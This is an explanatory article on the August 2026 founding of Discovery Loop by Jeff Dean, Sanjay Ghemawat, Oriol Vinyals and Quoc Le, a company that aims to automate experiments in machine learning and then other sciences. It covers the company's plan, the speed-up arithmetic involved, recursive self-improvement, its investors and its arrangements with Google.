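# The Founding of Discovery Loop by Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le

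## How the company was founded

Discovery Loop is an artificial intelligence company in Palo Alto, California. Four senior Google researchers, Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, announced it on August 5, 2026, with Dean as chief executive. They want to automate the experimental loop, the cycle of proposing an experiment, implementing it, running it, evaluating the result and choosing the next one. They are starting with machine learning research and intend to move on to other sciences and engineering.

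The plan depends on agents, AI models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. Agents that run thousands of experiments need a great deal of compute, the processing capacity, mostly on AI chips, used to train and run models and experiments. To pay for the work, the founders raised $1.2 billion in a seed round, a start-up's first substantial sale of shares to investors. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the law firm that advised on the launch, the company's legal name is Discovery Loop, Inc., and it is a Delaware public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside the owners' financial interests.

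### The four founders

Dean wrote in his launch announcement that the four had worked together for between 14 and 30 years. At least one of these partnerships therefore began around 1996, about two years before the founding of Google, the company they were leaving. Jordan Jacobs and Dean reprinted the announcement in the newsletter of Radical Ventures, Jacobs's venture capital firm and one of the two that led the seed round.

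Jeff Dean, who was 58 at the launch, received his doctorate from the University of Washington in 1996 and joined Google in 1999. Google then had 20 people, working above what is now a T-Mobile store in Palo Alto, according to GeekWire. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Two of Gemini's co-leads on Google's path to AGI* credits him with systems including MapReduce, which splits a huge calculation across thousands of ordinary machines and collects the results; BigTable, a database for data too large for one machine; and TensorFlow, software for building and training neural networks. He was head of Google AI from 2018 to 2023 and then Google's chief scientist until he left, according to Fore (2026) in *Ex-Google chief scientist tells Gen Z the trick is not to master*.

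That change of post came in April 2023, when Google merged Google Brain, its in-house deep learning group, into DeepMind, the London lab it already owned, and put DeepMind's Demis Hassabis in charge of both. Fortune (2023), citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that Dean would move out of management. But he kept a large technical role. Constantin (2026) noted in *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* that Dean's LinkedIn page still called him "Gemini overall co-technical lead" on the day he left Google. Gemini is Google's main family of AI models.

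Sanjay Ghemawat has worked with Dean for more than two decades, and he left as a Google Senior Fellow, one of the company's highest engineering ranks. He is best known for infrastructure that Google's products run on. The Google File System spreads files over many cheap machines and keeps several copies of each piece, so no data is lost when one machine breaks. He and Dean designed MapReduce. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, and Hassabis published the memos announcing the departures in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. In his memo, Pichai credited Dean and Ghemawat with helping to drive everything from early search infrastructure to the neural networks behind modern AI.

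Oriol Vinyals came to Google in 2013 after what he called "a quick email exchange" with Dean. He worked on sequence-to-sequence models, which turn one string of symbols, such as an English sentence, into another, such as its French translation. He also worked on distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. He later helped lead AlphaStar, a system that beat professional players of the strategy game StarCraft II. His last post was vice president of research at Google DeepMind, where he was also a co-lead of Gemini.

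Quoc Le was one of the founders of Google Brain. He also worked on sequence-to-sequence models, and today's translation software builds on that work, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist*. He worked at Google as an AI researcher until he left. His work on neural architecture search, in which an algorithm rather than a person designs a neural network's structure, is probably closer to the new company's aim than anything else the four founders had done before.

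The founders say on Discovery Loop's launch-day website that between them they pioneered or led the creation of more than twenty systems and methods, from Google Search and Google Translate to Gemini and chain of thought reasoning. They share the credit for some of these with many other people. For example, the list includes AlphaFold, the protein-structure system for which Hassabis and John Jumper, who are not founders of the company, won a Nobel Prize in 2024.

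### From a speech in June to a pitch in July

In June 2026 Dean spoke at the commencement of the University of Washington's computer science school. He told the graduates how he "got the itch to join a startup in 1999" but gave no sign that he was considering another. He did list tools to speed up scientific discovery and engineering among the problems he thought worth solving, and he said software lets small groups build things with enormous impact. GeekWire highlighted both remarks only after the launch. On their own they are weak evidence that he was already planning the company, since a chief scientist at Google could have said either in any recent year.

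A stronger public sign of the company followed on July 25, when Dean spoke at the Startup School of Y Combinator, a well-known investor in very young companies. *Four Top Google Scientists Are Leaving to Start Their Own AI Company* (Small, 2026) reports that he described the exact concept of Discovery Loop to 6,000 aspiring founders without mentioning that it was already his own secret start-up.

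Before the launch, Steven Levy interviewed all four founders for Wired, and Dean spoke to The New York Times. Other outlets were already quoting both interviews on August 5. GeekWire and Constantin, both citing Wired, report that the idea had come together only in the previous few weeks.

The founders had most likely begun work on the company before July 25, when Dean presented it at Startup School as a company in all but name. The idea could still have been only weeks old, since a plan that was four or five weeks old at the launch on August 5 would have been two or three weeks old at the talk. Jacobs wrote in launch week that the founders had shown Radical their slides "just a few weeks back". Dean's announcement adds that they had pitched to a handful of venture firms, and by August 5 they had picked two to lead the round and four more investors to join it. Small reports that Pichai also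 tried to talk the group into staying. The eleven days between the talk and the launch would have been very little time for all of this.

The company may not yet have existed in law by then. Wilson Sonsini gives a date for the announcement but none for the incorporation, and Dean (2026), in *Our Seed Round*, puts the founding in August. It is safest to read Small's "secret start-up" as a plan that had people and a pitch. Wired's "weeks" must refer to the idea for this company, since the idea of automating parts of machine learning research was years old and Le had worked on it himself.

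### August 5

Pichai and Hassabis told Google DeepMind's staff about a change of leadership at the end of the London working day, and within minutes news broke that Dean and several colleagues were leaving. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, describes the London office as shocked. Pichai's memo began with the leadership change and mentioned the departures near the end, naming only Dean and Ghemawat. Readers learned that Vinyals and Le were also leaving from Discovery Loop's website, which was live the same day. The departures mattered a good deal for Gemini because Dean and Vinyals were both co-leads.

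Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, while continuing to run Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the lab's chief technology officer, took over the lab's daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, with responsibility for Gemini's development. The change followed a difficult few months for the lab. In one week in June, it lost Noam Shazeer, another co-lead of Gemini, to OpenAI and John Jumper to Anthropic. Google had presented its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, in May and promised to release it in June. It missed that date and another in mid-July, and was still testing the model in early August.

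Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the reshuffle moved power from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, which a Google spokesperson disputed. The Information wrote that the news didn't mean much, since Kavukcuoglu had in practice already been running the lab day to day.

A Google spokesperson said that the two moves were unrelated, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, though many people read the two announcements as one event. A company would say this whether or not it was true, but the founders' timetable gives the denial some support. They had been pitching investors for weeks and needed a launch date whatever happened to Hassabis. Google may have preferred to break all the news at once.

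### Why they left

Dean gave as his reason the kind of company he wanted to work in, telling The New York Times that the founders might make decisions "not necessarily in the company's purest financial interests". According to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, he meant that a team outside a public company has room to do this. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* takes him to mean more leeway to pursue scientific discoveries. The choice of a public benefit corporation fits Dean's reason, though he did not say which decisions Google had kept him from making.

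Vinyals gave a more personal explanation. In a farewell note on X, he wrote that Dean, who had brought him to Google, "is challenging me to take the next leap". Pichai said simply that Dean wanted to try something new after 27 years.

The Decoder called it unusual that Dean's announcement neither thanked Google nor mentioned his 27 years there, and suggested that there might be more to his exit, given how far Google's models had fallen behind in coding. Dean soon posted a farewell that warmly thanked his colleagues, and The Decoder added it to the article as an update. Peter J. Liu, who used to work at Google, wrote in a post he later deleted that the Gemini leadership had left and more talent would follow, without explaining why the four founders had left.

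Nolan's interviews with three current DeepMind employees and one former employee provide something closer to evidence about motives. They attributed the wider run of departures to aggressive offers from rivals, frustration at being behind, and the hope of getting rich on shares in labs that were about to go public. They also described burnout, and one engineer spoke of 60-hour weeks. These reasons explain moves to OpenAI or Anthropic, but they fit less well for people who left to start a company with no product and with Google as an investor and supplier of compute. Frustration could still have played a part, though none of the founders has said so.

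Google also faced an internal dispute over military use of its AI. In April the company had agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose, and more than 580 employees signed a letter of protest. Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher who resigned over the deal in June, had tried to enlist Dean's support. Nolan does not report Dean's answer or connect the dispute to his departure, and it would be a guess to read Dean's remark about financial interests as a reference to it.

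### Hiring

The founders launched the company with no staff and no office. Dean wrote in his announcement that the "immediate order of business" was to find office space and hire a founding team, both within a few weeks. The company said on its website that the team would be lean and work in person.

Dean writes in *Our Seed Round* that thousands of applications arrived within 24 hours of the launch. Before the company had an office, he and his colleagues held more than 400 interviews in person, mostly over coffee at a favourite café. On August 18, during this period, he gave his first public talk since leaving Google, at a symposium of the Asian American Scholar Forum. Fore reports that he recommended working on problems that take about five years, because one that takes two may be too obvious to yield a breakthrough and one that takes twenty is probably too ambitious without a clear idea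 of how to attack it. He didn't apply the rule to his own company, but it suggests how much patience he would expect from the people he was hiring.

By December 2, seventeen weeks after the launch, the team had grown to 43. If that includes the four founders and each interview was with a different person, fewer than one in ten of the people they met had joined. Dean says he looks for people who collaborate rather than compete, can tackle a wide range of problems and believe in the mission. The team includes both people with decades of experience and people early in their careers. Several won medals at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils, and many have founded companies or led important projects.

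Dean also mentions that three members of the team hold the ACM Prize in Computing, a major award for computer scientists in early or mid-career, and Stanciuc (2026) repeats the figure in *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*. Two of the three are Dean and Ghemawat, who shared the award in 2012, when it had a different name, so the figure is weaker evidence of successful recruiting than it seems. The counts of applications and interviews come from Dean alone. They are plausible for founders this famous, but they measure how many people wanted to work with them rather than whether the plan will work.

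## The founders' case: automate the whole cycle of experiments

On Discovery Loop's website, the founders call the scientific method one of humanity's greatest tools but note that people still carry out its experimental loop by hand. In many fields, each cycle is slow and labour-intensive, and the cycles run one after another. The founders want to hand the whole loop to the most capable AI models available and run thousands of experiments at the same time.

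Dean had already given a fuller version of the argument in July, in an on-stage interview with Diana Hu of Y Combinator at Startup School. The newsletter writer Roger published much of the interview in Chinese translation in *Jeff Dean:AI 創業的 1% 法則*. Dean said that for more and more problems, software can carry out the whole loop with very little delay, so a team can run a huge number of experiments where it used to run a few. He also wanted software that splits a large goal into subproblems, gives each one its own automated loop and combines the best answers.

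Suppose the goal is a language model as good as the current one at half the training cost. One loop could work on the mix of training data, another on the structure of the network, and a third on the low-level code that runs on the chips. Combining the results is difficult because improvements interact. A data mix that helps a small network may not help a large one, so the combined design needs its own experiments.

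Computers already do part of this work, and Dean has spent much of his career getting them to do it. He discussed this with Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, at the Asian American Scholar Forum's symposium. (The talk must have been on August 7, the date given in a Chinese transcript published on August 8, 虎嗅网's *Jeff Dean离开Google后首亮相* (2026), although Fore gives August 18.) Dean explained that with DistBelief, Google's internal predecessor of TensorFlow, a researcher described a neural network and the software spread the calculation over the available hardware, so the researcher didn't need to think about whether that meant a hundred servers or five hundred graphics chips.

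Google's later Pathways system took this further. In Sequoia Capital's May 2025 interview, *LIVE*, Dean said a researcher can try an idea on four or eight chips, then change one number in the program and run it again on 10,000. So running experiments at Google had needed fairly little human labour for years. People still did most of the work of proposing, implementing and judging them, which Discovery Loop wants to automate.

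The founders cite the same history as the reason they should be the ones to try. In the launch announcement that Jacobs reprinted, Dean wrote that the job takes strong expertise in both machine learning and large-scale systems. Thousands of agents sharing a cluster will compete for the same chips, overwrite each other's files and lose work when machines fail. Dean and Ghemawat have worked on problems like these since Google's early years.

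### One experiment, step by step

A small machine learning experiment shows what the founders would change. The example here is an illustration, not one of theirs.

A neural network learns through many small corrections to its internal numbers, and the learning rate sets the size of each correction. A rate that is too high makes training unstable, and one that is too low wastes compute. Engineers usually raise the rate at the start and lower it later, and the exact schedule affects how good the finished model is. Suppose a team lowers the rate gradually through most of the run, and someone wonders whether it would be better to hold it steady for longer and then drop it quickly near the end.

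Today a person comes up with that idea, perhaps after reading a paper or noticing something odd in a training curve. The researcher writes down what to change, what to keep fixed and what would count as success, and probably tries three or four versions. In an automated system, a model would start by reading the results of earlier experiments and the published literature. It could then propose forty versions, combining four lengths for the steady period, five peak rates and two shapes for the final drop.

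Dean thinks breadth of knowledge will help with this step. According to Fore, he told the symposium that a single model can offer "Ph.D.-level expertise" in many domains, and he advised students to skim a hundred abstracts for ideas that nobody has connected yet. A model can skim far more, but one of the sceptics' main doubts is whether it would recognise the connection that matters.

Next, the researcher edits the training code, checks that the learning rate follows the intended curve, and submits the job to the cluster. A coding agent would do all of this and test the code before using much compute. A bug at this stage can make a good idea look bad. According to 虎嗅网, Dean recalled at the symposium that before researchers shared code in a common framework, different people would implement the same paper and get very different performance. An agent that saves the exact code for every experiment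 would at least make such differences easy to trace.

Then the cluster trains small models with the old schedule and the new one, on the same data and from several random starting points. The researcher has little to do at this stage except restart failed jobs. Software could restart them at any hour and stop hopeless runs early, but the chips would still limit how fast a training run can finish.

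When the runs end, the researcher compares the models' errors on text that was not in the training data. Repeated runs show how much the error varies by chance. If the new schedule lowers the error by 0.01, but two runs of the old schedule differ by 0.02, the team has learned little. A program can make this comparison without human judgement, so the error is a measurable outcome in the founders' sense.

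The last step is choosing what to do next. Dean told Hu that people on large research teams now think of ideas, run many small experiments, test the promising ones at a larger scale and add the winners to the recipe for the next model. He saw no real barrier to automating much more of this. The models would decide what to explore, run large numbers of experiments and adopt what works far sooner. In his view, the goal is to maximise discoveries per unit of compute. That is a demanding standard for a plan built on parallel experiments, because testing forty versions of a schedule takes about ten times as much compute as testing four, and most of them will be useless.

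Dean and Ghemawat had tried a small version of the loop at Google a few weeks before the talk. They were speeding up low-level code that a very large number of Google's programs depend on, so even a small gain was worth having. An engineer normally measures how long an operation takes, changes the code, measures again and repeats. Dean and Ghemawat wrote these steps down as a "skill", a set of instructions that a model can follow, and had the model repeat them. Dean said only that it seemed to work well for some problems.

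Longer tasks are harder for agents. Hu said they tend to go off course around the thirtieth or fortieth step, and Dean agreed, adding that they sometimes stop after ten or so interactions with their tools. He blamed unfamiliar work, since a model's performance can drop quickly when a task differs from its training. One remedy is to give the model better skills. Another is to have several agents try different approaches to the same problem, and use another model to pick the attempts that look promising and drop the rest.

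Rough arithmetic shows why this second remedy could help so much. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, it finishes a fifty-step task only about 36% of the time. With four independent agents, the chance that at least one finishes is about 84%. Real agents make some of the same mistakes, so the true gain would be smaller. The system also has to identify which of the four succeeded, which it can do much more reliably when the result is a number, like the error in the learning-rate experiment.

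### Where the speed would come from

Suppose the learning-rate experiment takes five days. The researcher spends half a day proposing it, one and a half days implementing it and one day analysing the results, and the training run takes two days. These figures are also illustrative. Automation could cut the three human days to three hours, or 0.125 of a day. With *h* for the human time, *a* for the automated time that replaces it and *r* for the length of the run, the gain is

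$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{h + r}{a + r} = \frac{3 + 2}{0.125 + 2} \approx 2.4$$

The cycle falls from five days to about 2.1. Even if the agents did their part instantly, the run would still take two days, so the cycle could be at most 2.5 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law: the part of a job that you can't speed up limits how much faster the whole job can get.

A speed-up of 2.4 wouldn't transform science on its own, so most of the gain has to come from running many loops in parallel. Each loop needs three days of human work out of every five, so running a thousand by hand would take about 600 researchers, who would complete 200 experiments a day. An automated system with a thousand loops would complete about 470 a day. The number of people needed would no longer grow with the number of loops, so compute rather than staff would limit the number of experiments.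 This arithmetic underlies the founders' hope, stated on their website, that a handful of people could one day outpace "massive teams of scientists and engineers".

However, experiments that run at the same time can't use each other's results. If a discovery needs twenty experiments, each building on the one before, the automated system still takes about 42 days, compared with 100 by hand. Running a thousand loops helps most when there are many separate things to try, or when nobody knows which of many starting points will lead to a discovery.

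Machine learning probably has many such starting points. Dean told Sequoia's audience in 2025 that researchers weren't fully exploring one family of designs, in which some paths through a model would use a hundred or a thousand times as much compute as others. He expected "huge benefits" from this style of model, which could also grow new parts and shrink old ones. But the existing approach worked so well that it was hard to change completely. This is a good example of what cheap experiments could offer, though Dean wasn't talking about automated research. A team with 600 busy researchers may be reluctant to assign fifty of them to an unusual idea for a year, whereas an automated system with spare capacity could try it for the cost of the compute.

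The other way to gain speed is to shorten the run. If smaller models or better hardware cut training from two days to two hours while people still did the rest by hand, the whole cycle would be only 1.6 times as fast. Cutting both the run and the human work would bring the cycle down to five hours, 24 times as fast as before. So automation helps most where experiments are quick, which largely explains the order in which the founders want to proceed.

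### Machine learning first

According to its website, the company plans to automate machine learning research and engineering first, then use the results to improve its own technology, and then move on to other domains.

Machine learning comes first because every step of its experiments can happen inside a computer. The proposal is text, the implementation is code, the run takes place on a cluster and the result is a number. In *Google just funded the startup its 4 best people left to build*, Dominguez (2026) similarly attributes the choice to cheap, fast experiments, and quotes Dean as saying that in many domains "you can fully computerize that whole loop". Machine learning researchers who are waiting for chips can buy more, while biologists have to wait for cells to grow.

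In the launch announcement, Dean justified the second stage by saying that being "our own first customers" brings rapid feedback. If an agent misreads a result or the scheduling software leaves chips idle, the people who built it will notice the same day because their own experiment suffers. An outside customer might take weeks to report the fault, and might not want to share the data needed to find it. But engineers who build only for themselves can end up with a tool that suits nobody else. A materials scientist, for example, may not be able to state a problem as neatly as someone who trains models for a living.

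The third stage is much more ambitious. The founders write on the company's website that their approach will be able to solve "any learning loop with measurable outcomes" in science and engineering. Dean was more careful in his announcement. He expected the approach to help with "important subproblems" in nearly all of the fourteen Grand Challenges, a list of large problems that the US National Academy of Engineering published in 2008. The website names six of them: better medicines, health informatics, economical solar energy, clean water, cybersecurity and new tools for scientific discovery.

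Dean's claim about subproblems is easier to defend than the website's. A measurable outcome lets a system check whether an attempt worked, but it doesn't guarantee that a solution exists or that the system will find it with the compute it has. Hardly any Grand Challenge is a single learning loop. For example, an instrument can measure how much sunlight a new solar cell turns into electricity, but the price of solar power also depends on land, loans and connections to the grid.

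Some fields are much closer to machine learning than others. In cybersecurity, a program can often check whether an attack works or a repair blocks it. Small lists chip design, drug discovery and material science among the company's target fields. Chip design happens largely in simulation until someone manufactures the chip. Radical Ventures' *Discovery Loop*, the investor's page about the company, describes the later stages as a turn toward the physical world. At those stages, the loop has to include some way of handling real materials.

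### Better medicines, part by part

Engineering better medicines involves loops of almost every kind. This table divides the work of finding a new drug once scientists have chosen which protein in the body it should act on.

| Part of the work | What supplies the score | Where the loop runs |
|---|---|---|
| Find molecules that should bind to the protein | A simulator, or a neural network that imitates one | Computer |
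| Predict which molecules are toxic or won't dissolve | A model trained on past measurements | Computer, with regular laboratory checks |
| Work out how to make the molecule | Software can check the plan, but only a real reaction shows the yield | Computer, then laboratory |
| Test the molecule on the protein and on living cells | Instruments | Laboratory, possibly a robotic one |
| Show that the drug is safe and helps patients | Clinical trials | Hospitals and clinics |

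Dean's favourite example belongs in the first row. Many sciences rely on simulators that need a great deal of compute, such as quantum chemistry simulators, which calculate how electrons behave in a molecule. He told Sequoia's audience that researchers can train a neural network on a simulator's output to get an approximation that runs 300,000 times faster. A chemist could then "go to lunch and screen 10 million molecules". He gave the same figure for a quantum chemistry simulator in his Startup School talk, according to Summify's *Jeff Dean*, an automated English summary.

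Screening ten million molecules over an hour's lunch means spending about a third of a millisecond on each. At the original simulator's speed, each molecule would take nearly two minutes, and the whole batch would take about 34 years on the same machine. The speedup helps in the same way as shortening the run in the learning-rate example, but it is far larger. Chemists could use the approximation for only a handful of molecules at the original speed, while at the faster speed an automated loop can use it millions of times.

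But the network learns from the simulator, so it copies the simulator's errors and adds some of its own, especially for molecules unlike those in its training data. A loop that searches millions of candidates for the highest score also tends to find those whose scores are wrongly high. It is therefore sensible to run the best few thousand through the slow simulator again, and then make the best few dozen in a laboratory.

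Laboratory work can be partly automated too. In Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, Jason Kelly of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks describes a project with OpenAI that gave a reasoning model access to a robotic laboratory. The model beat the previous best result in a biochemistry task by 40%. The robots ran experiments around the clock, and the model shared data across a hundred hypotheses at once. Kelly expects such laboratories to produce ten times as much data per dollar, with most of the money spent on chemicals instead of staff and buildings.

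This is good support, from people unconnected to Discovery Loop, for the founders' claim that the method can work outside a computer. It also shows that the loop is harder to scale in a lab. A hundred hypotheses is a lot for a biochemist but well short of the thousands of parallel experiments the founders want, and every extra test uses up chemicals.

Clinical trials are the slowest part of drug development. If a drug took ten years to develop and six of them went on trials, doing all the earlier work instantly would still leave six years. Automated loops could probably help more by choosing better candidates. Most drugs that enter trials fail, so even modestly better candidates could save more time and money than a faster search. It would take years of trials to find out whether the candidates were better.

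### How the process becomes recursive

Machine learning research can improve the system that does it, whereas a new drug doesn't make a laboratory better at finding drugs. If an AI finds a better way of setting the learning rate, for example, that method can be used directly to train the next model, which may then propose better experiments, write code with fewer bugs and read results more carefully. This process is called recursive self-improvement.

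Some improvements would help more simply, by freeing compute. Dean told Song about mixture-of-experts models, which contain many specialised parts and use only a few of them for each piece of input. In his team's early experiments, these models used training compute nearly ten times more efficiently than the standard models of the day. A company that made a similar discovery could train roughly ten models with the compute it once needed for one, and so run more experiments in search of the next discovery. Few findings are nearly that large, but Dean said in 2025 that better algorithms had mattered as much as better and more plentiful hardware from one generation of Gemini to the next, or maybe more.

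How much the system can improve itself depends on whether the gains stay the same size. If each round of research made it 5% more productive, it would be 63% more productive after ten rounds and more than eleven times as productive after fifty. If each gain were only half as large as the one before, because the easy improvements came first, the total would level off at about 10%. The founders have described the mechanism without estimating the size of the gains. Their case doesn't require the gains to stay constant, since a system that stopped improving itself after a year could still be very useful to chemists.

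Hardware adds a slower loop. *Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview from Dean's time at Google, describes his vision of a "mutually-reinforcing loop of hardware and algorithmic design". Engineers learn from better algorithms what kind of chip to build, and better chips make new algorithms practical. Google's first TPU, the AI chip that Dean helped start in 2013, used 30 to 80 times less energy than the ordinary processors and graphics chips of its day, by his account in Roger. But chips take years to design and manufacture, so this loop runs far less often than one that changes only software.

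The founders describe this more plainly than their investors do. On their website, they write about using automated machine learning to "rapidly optimize our own technology stack". Radical Ventures describes an AI that "iterates recursively", which could mean only that each experiment builds on the last, as in any careful research. Dean was more direct at Startup School, where he predicted that in 2027 machine learning systems would increasingly improve their own abilities by running large numbers of experiments. By December 2026, he was reporting that the company could already improve its systems automatically from the results of its experiments.

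His forecasts deserve some weight. In May 2025 he told Sequoia's audience that an AI at the level of a junior engineer was probably possible "in the next year-ish". Fourteen months later Hu asked him how the prediction had turned out, and he called it quite accurate, depending on what one means by a junior engineer. He was judging his own prediction, but few people who followed coding agents over that period would rate it much lower.

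### What people would still do

Small's article for Entrepreneur describes the company's aim as AI that runs experiments "without a human in the loop". At Startup School, however, Dean allowed for some human direction. He said the models could choose what to explore, or a person could nudge them at the highest level, perhaps by suggesting a new idea for the network's structure. The system would then work out the experiments and run them.

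He thinks the scarce skill will be taste, the ability to choose which problem is worth solving. He argued that a researcher who solves a well-chosen problem does far more good than one who executes a dull project perfectly, and he doubted that models would necessarily choose well. Taste comes from trying many ideas and seeing over the years which ones mattered, according to Summify. If that's right, a company that automates the loop still needs experienced researchers, and it needs a way for young ones to gain experience when agents run most of the experiments.

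People would also have to say clearly what they want. Dean's example was translating a program from one programming language into another, which agents already do very well. The old program defines exactly what the new one should do, and its tests show whether the agent has succeeded. Most research goals are much vaguer. "Make the model better at chemistry" doesn't define "better", so an agent may run a thousand experiments on the wrong question. Someone has to turn the goal into a score before the loop can start.

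Dean had pictured the daily work in 2025 as managing "50 virtual interns". He said they would mostly do the right thing but would sometimes need to consult him about a choice, and he admitted that managing them would be complicated. A person couldn't consult with each of thousands of loops, so people would have to set priorities, look into unusual results, and leave ordinary decisions to the system.

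The founders' account of the human role has varied a little since the launch. In August they wrote on the website that they were building AI to "automatically solve important problems". In December, Dean wrote of systems that "enable researchers and engineers" to solve more complex ones. These accounts are compatible if people choose the problems and the system runs the loops, which is close to what Dean told Hu in July. But he presented the human nudge as optional, and he did not describe any point at which a person would have to approve a change before the system builds on it. Such approval hardly matters for a better learning-rate schedule, but it matters much more for a change to the model that will design the next round of experiments.

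## The backers' case, and the valuation reports

Discovery Loop's lead investors agreed to back it before it had a product, so they were investing mostly in its four founders and their idea. At the launch, Dean said he had begun planning the company five weeks earlier, according to *Alphabet shares fall 5% as AI pioneer Jeff Dean exits* (2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report.

Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the seed round, and Lightspeed, Kleiner Perkins, Doerr Capital and Alphabet joined them. In December Dean said that more than 200 individuals had also invested. He named Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, pioneers of deep learning; Jennifer Doudna, a Nobel-winning biochemist; John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford; Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols; and the AI researchers Fei-Fei Li and Raquel Urtasun.

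Several of these people have close ties to the founders or the lead investors. Hinton worked at Google with Dean for about ten years, Cerf joined Google in 2005, and Hennessy became chair of Alphabet's board in 2018. Jacobs, in *Radical Reads*, describes Li as Radical's scientific partner. Vinyals has joined LeCun's new venture fund, according to Stanciuc. John Doerr, of Doerr Capital, led Kleiner Perkins's investment in Google in 1999. Former colleagues can judge the founders better than strangers, but they may have invested more out of confidence in Dean than because they had studied the plan closely.

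### What the lead investors were buying

*Our Investment in Discovery Loop*, which Jacobs and Rosenberg published in launch week, gives Radical's reasons for investing. They begin by saying that Radical was built on the idea that AI will replace traditional software and unlock progress in science and engineering. They then repeat the founders' argument for automating experiments almost point for point.

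Like Dean, the two partners think the job needs people who know both AI and very large computing systems. They point out that the four founders have worked on everything from chips to models to products with billions of users. Most of the article is about the founders' careers, which the partners admit they can't describe "without sounding hyperbolic". They don't discuss what the company will sell, who its customers will be or what they paid for their shares.

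The founders had made much the same case to the investors. Dean published some of the pitch-deck slides at the launch, and Dominguez describes several of them. One shows Google Scholar rankings that place Le, Vinyals and Dean among the most-cited researchers in AI, and Dean and Ghemawat among the most-cited in distributed systems, the field of making many machines work as one. Another lists the mission and the fourteen Grand Challenges.

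A slide about management experience describes how Dean co-founded Google Brain, ran it when it had about 600 people, and later led research and AI teams that grew to about 4,400. Below these figures, the slide lists people from the founders' teams who went on to start companies, including founders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Mistral. Dominguez thinks this list was the real pitch, because it presents Discovery Loop's founders as the people who trained the rest of the industry.

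It is decent evidence that they can attract and recognise talent, which matters a great deal to a company that has to hire everyone. But with thousands of researchers passing through Google's teams during an AI boom, some were bound to start important companies. Many of them also left to compete with Google, and Discovery Loop's own employees could do the same.

Khosla Ventures seems to have needed less persuading. On August 7, Samir Kaul, a general partner there, told the hosts of TBPN, a daily technology talk show, that he was co-leading the round and hadn't seen a deck (*AI Viruses, OpenAI's First Device, WSJ Mansion Section*, 2026). The firm had known Dean for many years because its founder, Vinod Khosla, was a partner at Kleiner Perkins when Kleiner backed Google.

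Kaul also said that Khosla Ventures had turned down nearly all the other "neo labs", the AI research companies that star researchers have founded since OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought talent alone couldn't justify their prices. One of the hosts argued that if a small lab makes a breakthrough, a large one can recreate it and immediately sell it to millions of businesses. Kaul agreed, and said this was why his firm had stayed away.

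He made an exception for Discovery Loop partly because of the founders' reputations. He argued that people who had spent decades at Google wouldn't risk their legacy unless they thought the new work was very meaningful. He also liked the speed of the feedback. Coding-agent start-ups are doing well, he said, because users can see at once whether the code works. Discovery Loop would try to make research results as quick to check, for example in the search for new materials for batteries, solar cells or fusion reactor magnets.

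Neither reason really answers the host's objection. Fast feedback helps OpenAI and Google at least as much as it helps a small company, and they have far more chips. Discovery Loop would need a way to keep competitors from using what it finds. A better training method is hard to protect, because competitors can rediscover it or hire someone who knows it. A new battery material would be easier to protect because the company could patent it. Kaul didn't make this argument, but it may be the best version of his case. If it is right, the later move into other sciences matters more to the investors than its place at the end of the plan suggests.

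### Google's terms

In the memos that Pichai and Hassabis published on launch day, Pichai said Google would be a founding investor in the new company and its cloud partner, and would work with it on "a research framework for ML systems" and related infrastructure. The framework is probably software like TensorFlow. Wilson Sonsini calls the compute arrangement a long-term partnership, and Dominguez reports that Alphabet will supply compute for at least the first year.

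Google hasn't published the size of its investment, how much of it is in cash and how much in compute, or who will own the results of the joint work. A discount on scarce chips, or early access to them, could well be worth more to the founders than more cash. At an assumed price of $3 an hour for one AI chip, the entire $1.2 billion would run about 45,000 chips for a year and leave nothing for salaries.

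The deal can be read as Google keeping a share in work it was going to lose anyway. Dominguez argues that Alphabet paid to be close to a process that could become very valuable, because staying out would have cost more than the investment. He also points out that California bans non-compete agreements, so Google could not legally stop the founders from starting a similar company. Google could not have cut off their funding either, because two venture firms were ready to lead the round. The joint framework might even bring some of their work back to Google. Ghemawat said they wanted to build things differently from how Google does now, since its systems are designed for search, advertising and huge consumer apps.

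Google has made this kind of arrangement before. It owns about 14% of Anthropic, according to TBPN's hosts, but has no votes or board seat. It also sells Anthropic large numbers of its chips. Google's venture arm, GV, co-led an investment in Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up with a plan very similar to Discovery Loop's.

The money is small by Google's standards. *Alphabet Stock Tumbles Following Major AI Reshuffle and Executive Departure* (Raghunath, 2026) reports that Alphabet expects to spend up to $205 billion this year on data centres, chips and other long-lived equipment. At that rate, it spends as much as the whole seed round about every two days. Discovery Loop will probably pay some of Alphabet's investment back to it for cloud services.

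The less flattering reading is that Google is funding a rival. Discovery Loop is starting with machine learning research, as the Gemini team does, and Jacobs and Rosenberg expect it to develop state-of-the-art models. Google's backing also makes the company look safer to Google engineers it might want to hire, and chips running the company's experiments can't be used to train Gemini at the same time.

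The research firm SemiAnalysis had already made that last complaint about Anthropic. TBPN's hosts read out its estimate that more than 20% of the TPUs Google ships between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027 will go directly to Anthropic. SemiAnalysis thought Google DeepMind was no longer one of the leading AI labs, and blamed both this allocation of compute and the loss of researchers.

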